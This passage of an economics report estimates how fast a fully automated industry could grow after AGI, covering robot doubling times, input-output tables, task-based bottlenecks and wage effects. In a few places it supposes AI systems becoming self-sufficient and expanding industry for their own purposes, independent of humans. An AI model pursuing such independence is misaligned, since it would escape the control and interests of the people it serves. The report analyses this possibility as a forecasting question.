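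The rise in robot numbers has arguably begun, but Eastmoney reports that most of the latest growth was in parks, shops and other public places. Lee's argument depends on whether robots can do useful work reliably, so an equal increase in factory robots would be much stronger evidence against him.

Cotra wants graphs of improvements in robot hands and of humanoid production. If hands remain poor, she would ask whether anybody could build a great one for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. She would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose control made no progress over the next couple of years. She would also expect slower progress overall if machines weren't taking over more of the work in places such as TSMC's factories.

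Researchers could test both views more directly by publishing robots' average time between breakdowns, the hours of human repair per hour of robot work, and the share of tasks that a robot can do under human control but not under AI control. A large share of such tasks would support Cotra and Binder, while human operators failing at the same tasks as the AI would support Lee and Brooks.

These measures would give little warning of another route that Cotra takes seriously. Very capable AIs might become self-sufficient without millions of humanoids by directing people and robots in biological laboratories to develop tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere close to building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency and its ability to land on a branch.

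## Calculating how fast automated industry could expand

Once robots can do every physical task, industry still has to build them, along with the mines, steel mills and power stations they need. A forecaster therefore has to add this construction time to the date when capable robots arrive. How long construction takes depends mainly on the doubling time of automated industry. Damon Binder and the research organisation Forethought each calculate an initial doubling time of about a year, assuming that AI can already do all mental work and can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies.

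### AI-directed workers, robot factories and tiny machines

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect industry to expand in three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour, because AI will probably be able to plan physical work before robots can do it. Workers would carry cameras and microphones, perhaps just their phones, and an AI would watch them and give advice in real time. AI could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects.

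Robots would then take over the physical work until they could build more robots without human help. Factories would make parts for each other's machines, so together they could reproduce the whole set, even though no single robot would copy itself. In the last stage, very small machines would take over, because small things are quicker to build. Some bacteria, for example, double in number within hours.

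Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace the workers. They multiply three factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workers perform like the best in their firm | 2 | In mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Firms perform like the best firms | 3 | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
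| Office workers move to manual jobs | 2 | A guess |

The product is 12, which they round to ten. They think AI might also make people more productive than today's best workers, but the factors are already generous. A worker three standard deviations above average is roughly the best in 740. The best firms are productive partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. Rich countries might double their manual workforce by moving office workers into manual jobs, but in most of the world manual workers are already the majority, so their number could not double this way.

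People who work faster also need more machines and materials. In a standard growth model where labour's share of income is two thirds, four times as much effective labour with the same machines raises output only about 2.5 times (4 to the power of ⅔). If better management then triples output, the total gain is about 7.6 times instead of 12. That would still be very large, but it would happen only once, because there are limits to how efficiently people can work. At this stage AI systems would still depend on people, even if they no longer needed human experts.

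### Two estimates of the first doubling

Robot factories can keep growing because their output includes more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate their initial doubling time in two ways.

One method is to divide the value of a factory's buildings and equipment by the value it adds each year. A table in the note has this fraction upside down, but the worked examples are right. A $1 billion factory that made $1 billion of new equipment a year could reproduce itself in a year. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. The note lists both amounts in billions, but they must be trillions, because Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses US Bureau of Economic Analysis data that put all private US plant and equipment at about $27 trillion. The error doesn't affect the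 doubling time, which depends only on the ratio.

This simple division leaves out two effects that nearly cancel out. New machines can help build others before the whole stock has doubled, and this compounding would shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years. But machines also wear out, and if 9% need replacing each year, the doubling time rises to about 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar get from two years to "1 year or less" mainly by assuming that superhuman AI would make the same equipment two to four times as productive. Their only support for this is the differences in productivity among today's workers and firms. They also assume that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of the robots that replace human staff.

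Their other estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, twice as productively as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would earn that back in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure to account for the cost of new factories. A robot maker today can spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in about one year, so its cost per robot would be ten times as high. Building factories unusually fast also costs more. These adjustments raise the estimate to between one and two years. The estimate falls back to a year or less if AI replaces the human mental work that might make up half the cost of a robot.

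Binder calculates a payback time of only six weeks, mostly because he assumes a cheaper robot. Neither calculation allows for the weaknesses of today's humanoids. The last two rows of the table show a robot that works half as fast as a person and spends eight hours a day charging or under repair.

| Robot | Price | Value of a year's work | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's, at $30 an hour around the clock | $30,000 | $263,000 | 6 weeks |
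| Davidson and Hadshar's | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months |
| Half speed, 16 hours a day, at $30 an hour | $30,000 | $88,000 | 4 months |
| Half speed, 16 hours a day, at $30 an hour | $100,000 | $88,000 | 14 months |

If the robot in the last row broke down permanently after a year, it would never pay for itself. The value of a robot's work would also fall once robots were common, because nobody would pay $30 for an hour of work that a machine could do for $1. Payback times are therefore a better guide to how much companies will want the first robots than to how fast they can build the next million.

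Davidson and Hadshar themselves give this method less weight. In the main text of their note, they estimate that the first doubling would take around a year, but in the appendix they conclude that it will probably take "a few years", and point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was high.

### What an input-output table can show

Manufacturing can't keep doubling unless mining, power and construction grow too. Binder's calculation includes them by using input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another. As IIOA's *Archives Exhibition Guide* explains, each column lists one industry's purchases. Dividing each purchase by the column total shows, for example, how many cents' worth of ore, electricity and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium.

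The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But production methods were changing slowly then, and full automation would change them much more.

Binder combines the recipes with official figures on the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. This lets him calculate an economy's maximum growth rate, which the mathematician John von Neumann defined as the fastest rate at which all its industries can grow together if the economy reinvests everything it makes.

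The calculation is easy with a single industry. Suppose each unit of yearly output leaves 0.5 units to reinvest, after paying for materials, energy and the replacement of worn-out machines. Suppose also that producing one unit a year requires 0.7 units of capital. The growth rate is

0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71

or 71% a year compounded continuously. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate, which comes to just under a year. If people consume half of what was available to reinvest, only 0.25 is left. The growth rate falls to 36% and the doubling time rises to 1.9 years.

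With two industries, the speed of growth also depends on how much capital each one needs. Suppose that making $1 of machinery a year takes 50 cents of installed machines and 20 cents of electricity, and that generating $1 of electricity a year takes $2.50 of installed machines. An economy that makes $1 of machinery a year then needs $1 of machines, half to make the machinery and half to generate the power. If nothing wears out, it can double in about eight months. If power stations cost twice as much, it needs $1.50 of machines and takes about a year to double. Expensive power stations therefore slow the growth of the whole economy, even though electricity is a small part of what it makes.

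Binder does the same for 402 US industries, using tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set. He finds that a fully automated economy with the same production methods could double its output roughly every year. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

Today's economy grows far more slowly than automated industry could because new factories are useless without people to staff them. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make the machines that staff them, it would be worth reinvesting much more.

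### How much the assumptions matter

The detailed results in *The AI Industrial Explosion* show how the doubling time changes with each assumption. In every row except the second, the paper assumes that factories run day and night, with breaks for maintenance, as they might in wartime.

| Assumption | Growth rate, continuous | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots cost $30,000 each and the economy reinvests everything | 79% | 11 months |
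| The same, but factories keep their 2017 hours | 56% | 15 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 46% | 18 months |
| Equipment waits three months before use, and buildings a year | 57% | 15 months |
| People consume half the output | About 40% | About 20 months |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries replaces fossil fuels | 45% | 18 months |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 50% | 17 months |

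In the August article, Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but his table shows the growth rate falling by about 40%. The cost of computing is especially uncertain. Binder assumes that an AI needs 10^15 operations a second to match a human brain, but the estimate he relies on has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. In reply to a comment, he accepted that growth could be much slower if AI needed a thousand times more computing power, but he expected the cost to fall quickly.

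Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy because the resources tied up in construction could otherwise have been used to expand production. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting two years adds about 10% to the cost of a building. In an economy growing at 79% a year, the same resources could have grown almost fivefold in two years. Builders commit resources gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. A one-year delay for buildings therefore corresponds to factories that take two years to build. That is slow by current standards, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

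The figures for solar power are optimistic. They use projected 2030 costs and assume four hours of battery storage, which a commenter objected would not be nearly enough for a reliable supply. Binder agreed. At today's costs, he puts the doubling time without fossil fuels at closer to two years.

Because these delays and costs would occur together, Binder also combines them. With the cost of robots, construction delays, and more expensive mining and energy all included, the doubling time is about 14 months if factories run day and night. If people also consume the amount that is optimal in a standard economic model, it rises to about two years and two months. If factories run for the same hours as in 2017, it is three years. Roughly one to three years is therefore a fairer summary of his results than one year. Even doubling in three years would be more than twice as fast as China's economy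 doubled during its three decades of about 10% annual growth.

### Metals, oil and chips

Raw materials would get harder to extract as the economy grew. Mined copper ore, for example, contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that this would fall to 0.25% by the time the economy was five times its present size. Miners would then have to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, which would take about twice as much machinery.

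This would hardly slow the economy, because mining is only about 1% of output. Even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 79% to 78%. Manufacturers could also switch to aluminium for most wiring. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

Oil is a tighter limit. The world has already extracted about half of what it can recover. According to Binder's estimates, doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels, and growing it fivefold would take more oil than remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. An expansion of more than a few doublings would therefore require building a new energy system while everything else was growing.

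Davidson and Hadshar are less worried about resources in general, because shortages have never capped economic growth. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* replied that nothing has ever capped growth, since the economy is still growing, but that people would surely have grown richer faster with unlimited good land. Past growth therefore doesn't rule out a severe slowdown. Binder's estimates for each metal are better evidence, and they suggest that metals would be a minor problem for the first few doublings.

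Shortages of complicated products are harder to find in the tables. Another commenter suggested that the most advanced chips might hold back growth because their production is complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

A serious weakness of the method is that input-output tables record averages for whole industries, so they don't show that chip factories depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, or on quartz from one small town. If ASML could expand only 30% a year, the supply of the most advanced chips might grow no faster, however cheap those chips were. Chip makers might get round this with older types of chip, which don't need ASML's most advanced machines. To find out whether such bottlenecks would limit growth, researchers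 would have to repeat the calculation with separate entries for the few products that are hardest to make.

### Starting from today's economy

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the fastest-growing mix, construction makes up about 20% of output, compared with 5% today, and machinery 17%, compared with 1% today. The economy has to build up these industries before growth reaches full speed.

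Binder first treats the expansion as an investment problem. If investors put 13% of national income into a fully automated sector, about as much as Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, total output would double in about five years. If they invested only 0.1%, it would take about twelve years. Starting with 130 times less money adds only seven years because the sector needs only about seven more doublings to catch up. Reluctant investors could therefore delay the expansion by years, but a small group of enthusiasts would be enough to start it.

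In a more realistic version, *The AI Industrial Explosion* follows 71 industries from their present size while keeping consumption at today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Power grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. With today's working hours, its output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 1.9. If factories run day and night, those times fall to 2.4 and 1.4 years.

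Adding construction delays of half a year and letting people consume half the output brings the first doubling back to 4.3 years, even with factories running day and night. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output barely helps, because the industries that make machines can't use the extra money any faster. Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save only a few months, since most are in use and houses contain little that is useful for building factories.

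In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Yearly doubling from the 54,000 humanoids that manufacturers may ship in 2026 would take about eight and a half years to produce 20 million. The model is faster because it assumes that investors already know the robots work and redirect machinery and materials to them at once. It leaves out the time investors would need to notice the opportunity and the first robot factories would need to gain experience. But companies may have begun shifting towards automation years before robots can do everything.

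Binder expects physical goods to get more expensive early in the boom, as robot makers outbid everyone else for machines and construction workers. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in industry than before. AI-directed human labour would be most valuable then, because it could increase robot production before robots could make each other.

AI might become self-sufficient before the whole economy doubles. If Cotra is right that an AI civilisation needs only millions of robots, there would be enough of them within four years in Binder's model. But those robots would also need their own mines, power stations and chip factories, so the date of self-sufficiency would depend on whichever of these took longest to build.

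### Better production methods and the limits to speed

Binder keeps the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed around human workers and their wages. Automated factories would not need car parks, canteens or office lighting. They could also use cheap equipment that wears out quickly, since in a fast-growing economy they mainly have to last long enough to build their successors. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds further improvements, such as bringing average factories up to the standard of the best, and uses US tables going back to 1947 to find cheaper ways to make each product.

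According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, removing only the buildings and equipment that exist to serve workers raises the growth rate from 79% to 115% a year, a doubling time of about seven months. But if solar power replaces fossil fuels, the rate is only 48%. A solar power industry would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, compared with about a month for today's mostly fossil-fuelled power industry. Better factories would therefore speed up growth much less without better power sources.

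Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up because manufacturers learn from experience. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. If robots and the factories that make them followed the same pattern, each halving of their cost would also halve the doubling time. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take half a year each, and so on. Thirty doublings, a billionfold increase, would then take about six years instead of thirty, and the last would take less than a day.

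Davidson and Hadshar get the factor of a billion by estimating that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots as efficient as a human body. When they wrote, fewer than 100,000 had ever been built. This is a very long extrapolation. Transistors have kept getting cheaper through an even larger increase in production, but Davidson and Hadshar call computer chips an outlier, and a single type of equipment that improved more slowly could hold back all the others. For the top speed, they rely more on comparisons with animals. They suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks.

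Binder reaches a similar figure for energy by a different method. He designs a solar power system that uses as little material as possible and lasts one year instead of 25. Including batteries and transmission over a distance of 1,000 kilometres, the system would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to build a copy of itself. Once he includes the factories that make it and the delays in building them, the shortest possible doubling time is 16 days. The design requires perovskite tandem solar cells, which manufacturers have not yet produced on a large scale. The limit also applies only to energy, and Binder thinks that robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could be slower.

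These speeds matter little for predicting the first few years, when builders will mostly have to use existing methods. They matter more for judging how much time people would have to react once the expansion was under way.

### Permits, regulation and slow adoption

Regulation could slow the build-out by delaying construction or by capping it. If every power station needs a permit that takes two years, growth starts later but needn't be much slower afterwards, because companies can apply two years early and commit few materials while they wait. But if a government approves only a fixed number of power stations each year, say 20, the economy can add no more in its tenth year than in its first, so output can no longer grow exponentially.

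The notes to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, state that industry could double about once a year even under heavy regulation. The tables only partly support this, because they include what American firms spent on complying with the rules of 2017 but not the factories that those rules prevented or that neighbours would oppose if construction quadrupled.

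Binder thinks regulation would slow robots but could hardly stop them, because a state that banned them would see its neighbours get rich. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) likewise argues that blocking rapid growth would generally take lasting global coordination. This is a strong argument against a permanent halt, but a weaker one against delays of five or ten years, which countries could impose without coordinating if each had its own reasons to be cautious. Also, far fewer places could build a complete AI supply chain than could host a robot factory.

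Slow adoption could also delay the expansion. Binder calls a few years of it "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is reasonable when forecasting the date of full automation from today, but a few years could double an estimate of the time from capable robots to a transformed economy. Binder adds that AI workers would fit into firms as new employees do, so they should spread faster than cars or trains did. This is more convincing for office work than for robots, which firms have to buy, install and repair.

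The calculation also assumes that machines can do everything, although Binder argues that production could grow twentyfold even if people still had to do one task in twenty. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair, because the tables show how fast machines could multiply if their owners wanted that above all else, but not whether the owners would want it.

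### Who would want so many machines

In the fastest-growing economy, most of the output is machinery, metal and factories, not cars for households. This partly answers a commenter on Binder's series who asked who would buy a car every other day if the economy doubled every month. Someone must still want the machinery and factories, and Binder expects competition to provide the motive. Suppose two countries start at the same size and can grow at 80% a year if they reinvest everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. A government that feared its rival would find it hard to accept falling that far behind.

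Ordinary demand would also be plentiful at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. After that, growth at the same speed would depend much more on rivalry, or on AI systems building more machines for their own purposes.

Binder measures physical output instead of gross domestic product (GDP), because prices would change so much that GDP could be misleading. For example, an economy might spend half its income on machines and half on childcare by people. If machine output rises a hundredfold, the price of machines falls by 99%, and childcare does not change, the economy still spends half its income on each. Statisticians who weight growth by spending would then report that GDP had risen about tenfold.

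Standard growth models can also produce extreme GDP growth. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) starts with 100 million AIs, each equivalent to a human worker, and assumes their number doubles every year. Once machines and buildings catch up, GDP roughly doubles every year too. This is only weak support for Binder's result, because the paper assumes how fast the number of AI workers grows, whereas Binder calculates how fast the economy could build what those workers need.

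Which measure to use depends on the purpose of the forecast. Household income depends on who owns the machines and what things cost, so a finance ministry trying to forecast it would learn little from physical output such as tonnes of steel. Physical output is a better guide to military power, which is partly why Binder worries about states that no longer need their citizens. It is also a better guide to whether AI could sustain itself, because an AI population would need working power stations and chip factories whatever their price.

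## Testing whether a few remaining human tasks hold everything back

Industry could double every one to three years if machines could do every task. Lee expects them to take over 95% to 99% of most jobs, with people doing the rest. A 95% automated economy might grow for years as if it were fully automated, or it might grow hardly faster than today's. The outcome depends on how essential the remaining tasks are to production and how many people can move into them.

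### The task model

Economists study this question with *task models*, in which output depends on how much of each task gets done. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out a version in which people can do every task and machines can do only some. If *X* is the amount of each task, output is

*Y* = *A* × (average of *X*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*s*

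Here *A* is the general level of technology and *s* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use about 5% more of it relative to the other. At an elasticity of zero, firms use tasks in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines, so the scarcest one determines output.

Aghion and his co-authors assume an elasticity below one. This makes every task a *weak link*, because if one is missing, no amount of the others can make up for it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, since damage to a single link can do great harm.

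An elasticity below one also produces *Baumol's cost disease*, named after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. When a task gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, but their total spending on it still falls. Industries that improve quickly therefore shrink as a share of the economy, as farming has, while services that improve slowly take up a larger share. Eventually, growth depends mostly on what Aghion and colleagues call "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

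### From 95% to 100%

Suppose production consists of 20 equally important tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. Without machines, 20 workers do one task each and together produce one unit of output. Machines then learn 19 of the tasks, and the workers can move to the twentieth.

| Machine work, compared with human work | Output if people must do the last task | Output if machines can do all 20 |
|---|---|---|
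| 10 times | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 87 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 294 | 1,001 |
| 10,000 times | 386 | 10,001 |

When machines do only ten times as much work as people, the last human task doesn't reduce output, because 20 workers can easily keep up with it. When machines do 100 times as much, that task reduces output by 14%, and at 10,000 times it reduces output by 96%. If machine work doubled every year, going from ten times to 10,000 times would take about ten years. Early growth is therefore poor evidence that there will be no bottleneck later.

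The middle column never passes 400. In general, if people must do a share *b* of the tasks, everyone moves into those tasks and machine work becomes limitless, output can rise by a factor of

*b*^(−1/(1−*s*))

This ceiling is the product of two effects. Each remaining task gets 1/*b* times as many workers, and the abundance of machine work raises output by a further factor of *b*^(−*s*/(1−*s*)). If workers can't change jobs, only the second effect remains.

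| Elasticity | 5% human, workers switch | 5% human, workers can't switch | 1% human, workers switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 (no gain) | 100 |
| 0.3 | 72 | 3.6 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 22,000 | 1,100 | 4.6 million |

Binder claims that twentyfold growth is still possible when one task in twenty needs a human. This matches the top row, so it is the most cautious estimate for an economy in which everyone can switch. If industry doubled every year, it would grow twentyfold in a little over four years, and Binder expects somebody to have automated the last tasks by then. This is plausible for tasks that are merely difficult, but less so for tasks that the law reserves for people.

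The twentyfold figure also assumes that "one task in twenty" means a twentieth of the work people do now. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines already did 81% of the tasks in US private business in 2023. If people kept 5% of all tasks, their share would fall from 19% to 5%, and each remaining task would get 3.8 times as many workers. At an elasticity of zero, the ceiling would be 3.8 times today's output. At 0.5, it would be about 25 times, given that labour earned 58% of income in 2023. Forecasters who quote a percentage of tasks should say whether they mean all tasks or only those people do now.

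How easily workers can switch tasks matters just as much. If only half of the freed workers could move into the remaining tasks, the ceilings of 20 and 400 would fall to about 10 and 210. Training also takes time, and an economy that doubled every year would grow sixteenfold during an American line worker's four-year apprenticeship. Workers directed by AI would need less training. Anything that made people twice as productive at the remaining tasks would double the ceiling.

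For self-sufficient AI, the last twentieth matters from the start, however much the economy can grow while people are there to do it.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. For the elasticity between capital (machines and buildings) and labour, they cite a review of earlier studies that also arrives at 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes machines and workers look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

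Such estimates come from modest changes in wages and machine prices, so they are a weak guide to a world with a thousand times more machine work. Computers are a better test because they have become so abundant. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as an elasticity below one predicts.

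Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. They find that at least 87% of the growth in *total factor productivity*, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from adding machines and workers, would have disappeared.

The same reasoning makes the gains from automating office work look small. If machines could do limitless amounts of the work that now earns half of all wages, or a third of national income, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, assuming the displaced office workers stayed idle. If they instead doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, the model would give a gain of 48%, and if the stock of machines doubled as well, output would be 2.4 times as high. That is still far from explosive growth, but it shows that the first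 estimate is small in large part because it leaves the displaced workers idle.

To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which research is also made up of tasks. Automation produces more ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. In one version, machines improve as quickly as they have across US business, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which means the model no longer applies. If people must always do a few per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

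In the slower version, whether the last few per cent of tasks are ever automated makes almost no difference for 75 years, so someone who expects slow progress can largely ignore them when forecasting this century. For someone who expects fast progress, the forecast after about 2050 depends almost entirely on whether those tasks are automated.

The measure of automation is the weakest part of this evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and say when machines took them over. If automation happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The slow simulation uses that figure.

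Critics mostly object to the assumed speed. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in the economists' fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to happen earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to economists' belief that bottlenecks are a serious constraint. The two explanations are compatible, since a bottleneck constrains growth only until somebody automates it.

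### How quickly the remaining tasks disappear

An economy can get ever closer to full automation without its growth speeding up. Aghion and his co-authors show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can settle at a steady rate. When machines are plentiful and people don't get better at their tasks, that rate is

growth = *x* / (1 − *s*)

where *x* is the fraction of remaining tasks automated per year. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of them a year gives growth of 2%, much like the past century's.

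By the same formula, 30% annual growth at an elasticity of 0.3 would require machines to take over 21% of the remaining human tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this rate has averaged 1.7% for US private business since 1950, and that it averaged 4.2% for the computer industry between 1987 and 2017. Automation would therefore have to spread through the whole economy five times as fast as it did through the computer industry, the most quickly automated industry. AI that could learn most office jobs within a few years would reach this pace for a while, but sustaining it would also require rapid automation of physical work.

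The last tasks may be automated more slowly than the first. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns from data that production generates, much as Tom Reed argues. Workers train their own replacements, and data from one task can help automate similar ones. But each extra piece of data helps less than the one before. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks left to people shrinks according to a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last.

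For example, if the share of tasks done by people were one divided by the number of years since automation began, it would be 10% after 10 years, 5% after 20 and 1% after 100. If the share instead halved every ten years, it would fall from 10% to 1% in 33 years. People would keep many of these tasks because machines, though able to do them, would still be too inefficient to be worth the expense.

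However, a long tail of human tasks need not prevent explosive growth. In Farboodi and her co-authors' model, growth becomes explosive when the economy can build more machines, even if tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Data improve the machines' work on existing tasks and let them take on new ones, and data don't wear out. This result depends on the assumption that enough production eventually yields enough data for nearly any task. If some skills leave no useful record, as Lee suspects of chip-making, the result would not hold for them.

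Research may have its own bottlenecks, such as experiments that can't be sped up. Even so, Davidson and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), find that growth can become explosive if automation advances quickly enough. How fast the human share of tasks falls may therefore matter more than how large it is in any given year.

### What happens to wages

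Being the last bottleneck may at first be worth very little to workers. In the 20-task example, human labour becomes scarce only once machines do 19 times as much work as people. Until then, the last task needs only some of the workers. The rest have to work alongside machines on automated tasks, so everyone earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. Once machine work passes that point, wages climb towards 400 times their original level, as long as the last task stays human.

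Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of machines. Automation lowers wages by pushing people into fewer tasks, while new machines raise wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. In one of their examples, machines can do ten times as much work as people and the elasticity is 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%.

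The four scenarios all use an elasticity of 0.5 but differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do the hardest human tasks.

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year, never all of them | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
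| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Reaches fast growth sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left | Grows as machines accumulate | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

A worker earns about 1.4 units of output at the start of these scenarios and 0.5 after the collapse, just over a third as much. The size of the fall depends on the simplifying assumption that one unit of capital can replace one worker at every automated task. The timing is more informative than the size, because it shows that wages can collapse while people are still indispensable. A labour ministry should therefore not assume that the need for human workers guarantees their pay.

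The fourth scenario also shows that a collapse can be temporary. Under the same assumptions, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Below that pace, faster automation is good for wages. Above 18%, wages stop growing because machines can't accumulate quickly enough to keep labour scarce.

When the model also includes an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually collapse even if some tasks always remain human, because there is a limit to how many machines are worth building. But if AI automates research, better technology raises the return on everything, including human labour, and wages can grow again after the collapse.

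In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about the level of pay. He assumes that machines can do all work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. A worker's wage then ends up no higher than the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI, although labour's share of national income would approach zero. For instance, if machines had 99 times the computing power needed to replace every worker, labour's share would be at most 1%.

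The final wage in Korinek and Suh's model is the same as people would earn in it with no machines at all. It looks low because they compare it with pay in a partly automated economy, where people are scarce and work with many machines. Whether full automation raises or lowers wages therefore depends partly on the starting point, and for people now in work the relevant starting point is the partly automated economy.

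### Whether automation can pay for itself

Falling wages could also slow automation by reducing the savings that pay for new machines. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define *breakaway* as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI are enough to pay for further automation. Before then, some of the money has to come from workers' savings.

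Suppose national income is 100, automation requires investment of 20, workers save 10% of their income, and the owners of machines and AI save 40% of theirs. If workers earn 60, the owners earn 40 and save 16, so workers' savings have to supply the other 4. If automation reduces workers' income to 40, the owners earn 60 and save 24, which is more than enough. This shift in income can bring about breakaway even if that step of automation slightly reduces output. But if the next stage of automation required investment of 30, the economy would depend on workers' savings again.

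Breakaway is a financial milestone that could come long before self-sufficient AI. A company could pay for all its new data centres from its own profits and still need electricians to build them. The model also doesn't test whether human tasks are a bottleneck, because Edhan and Hellman assume an elasticity of substitution above one between human and artificial labour, so enough AI can make up for a shortage of people. The model is more useful for judging whether a fast transition might run out of money. Governments and foreign investors could also fill a temporary funding gap, so a shortage of workers' savings seems more likely to delay automation than to stop it.

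Edhan and Hellman's work also implies that average pay in the surviving jobs can be a misleading indicator, because it can rise as automation nears completion even while total labour income falls. If 20 workers earning $100,000 each replaced 100 earning $50,000 each, average pay would double but total pay would fall by 60%.

### Jobs that customers want people to do

Some jobs may stay human because customers want a person to do them. Binder's examples are babysitting and singing, and Korinek and Suh discuss what they call the "nostalgic jobs" of priests, judges and lawmakers. If such jobs counted as weak links, they would eventually stop all growth.

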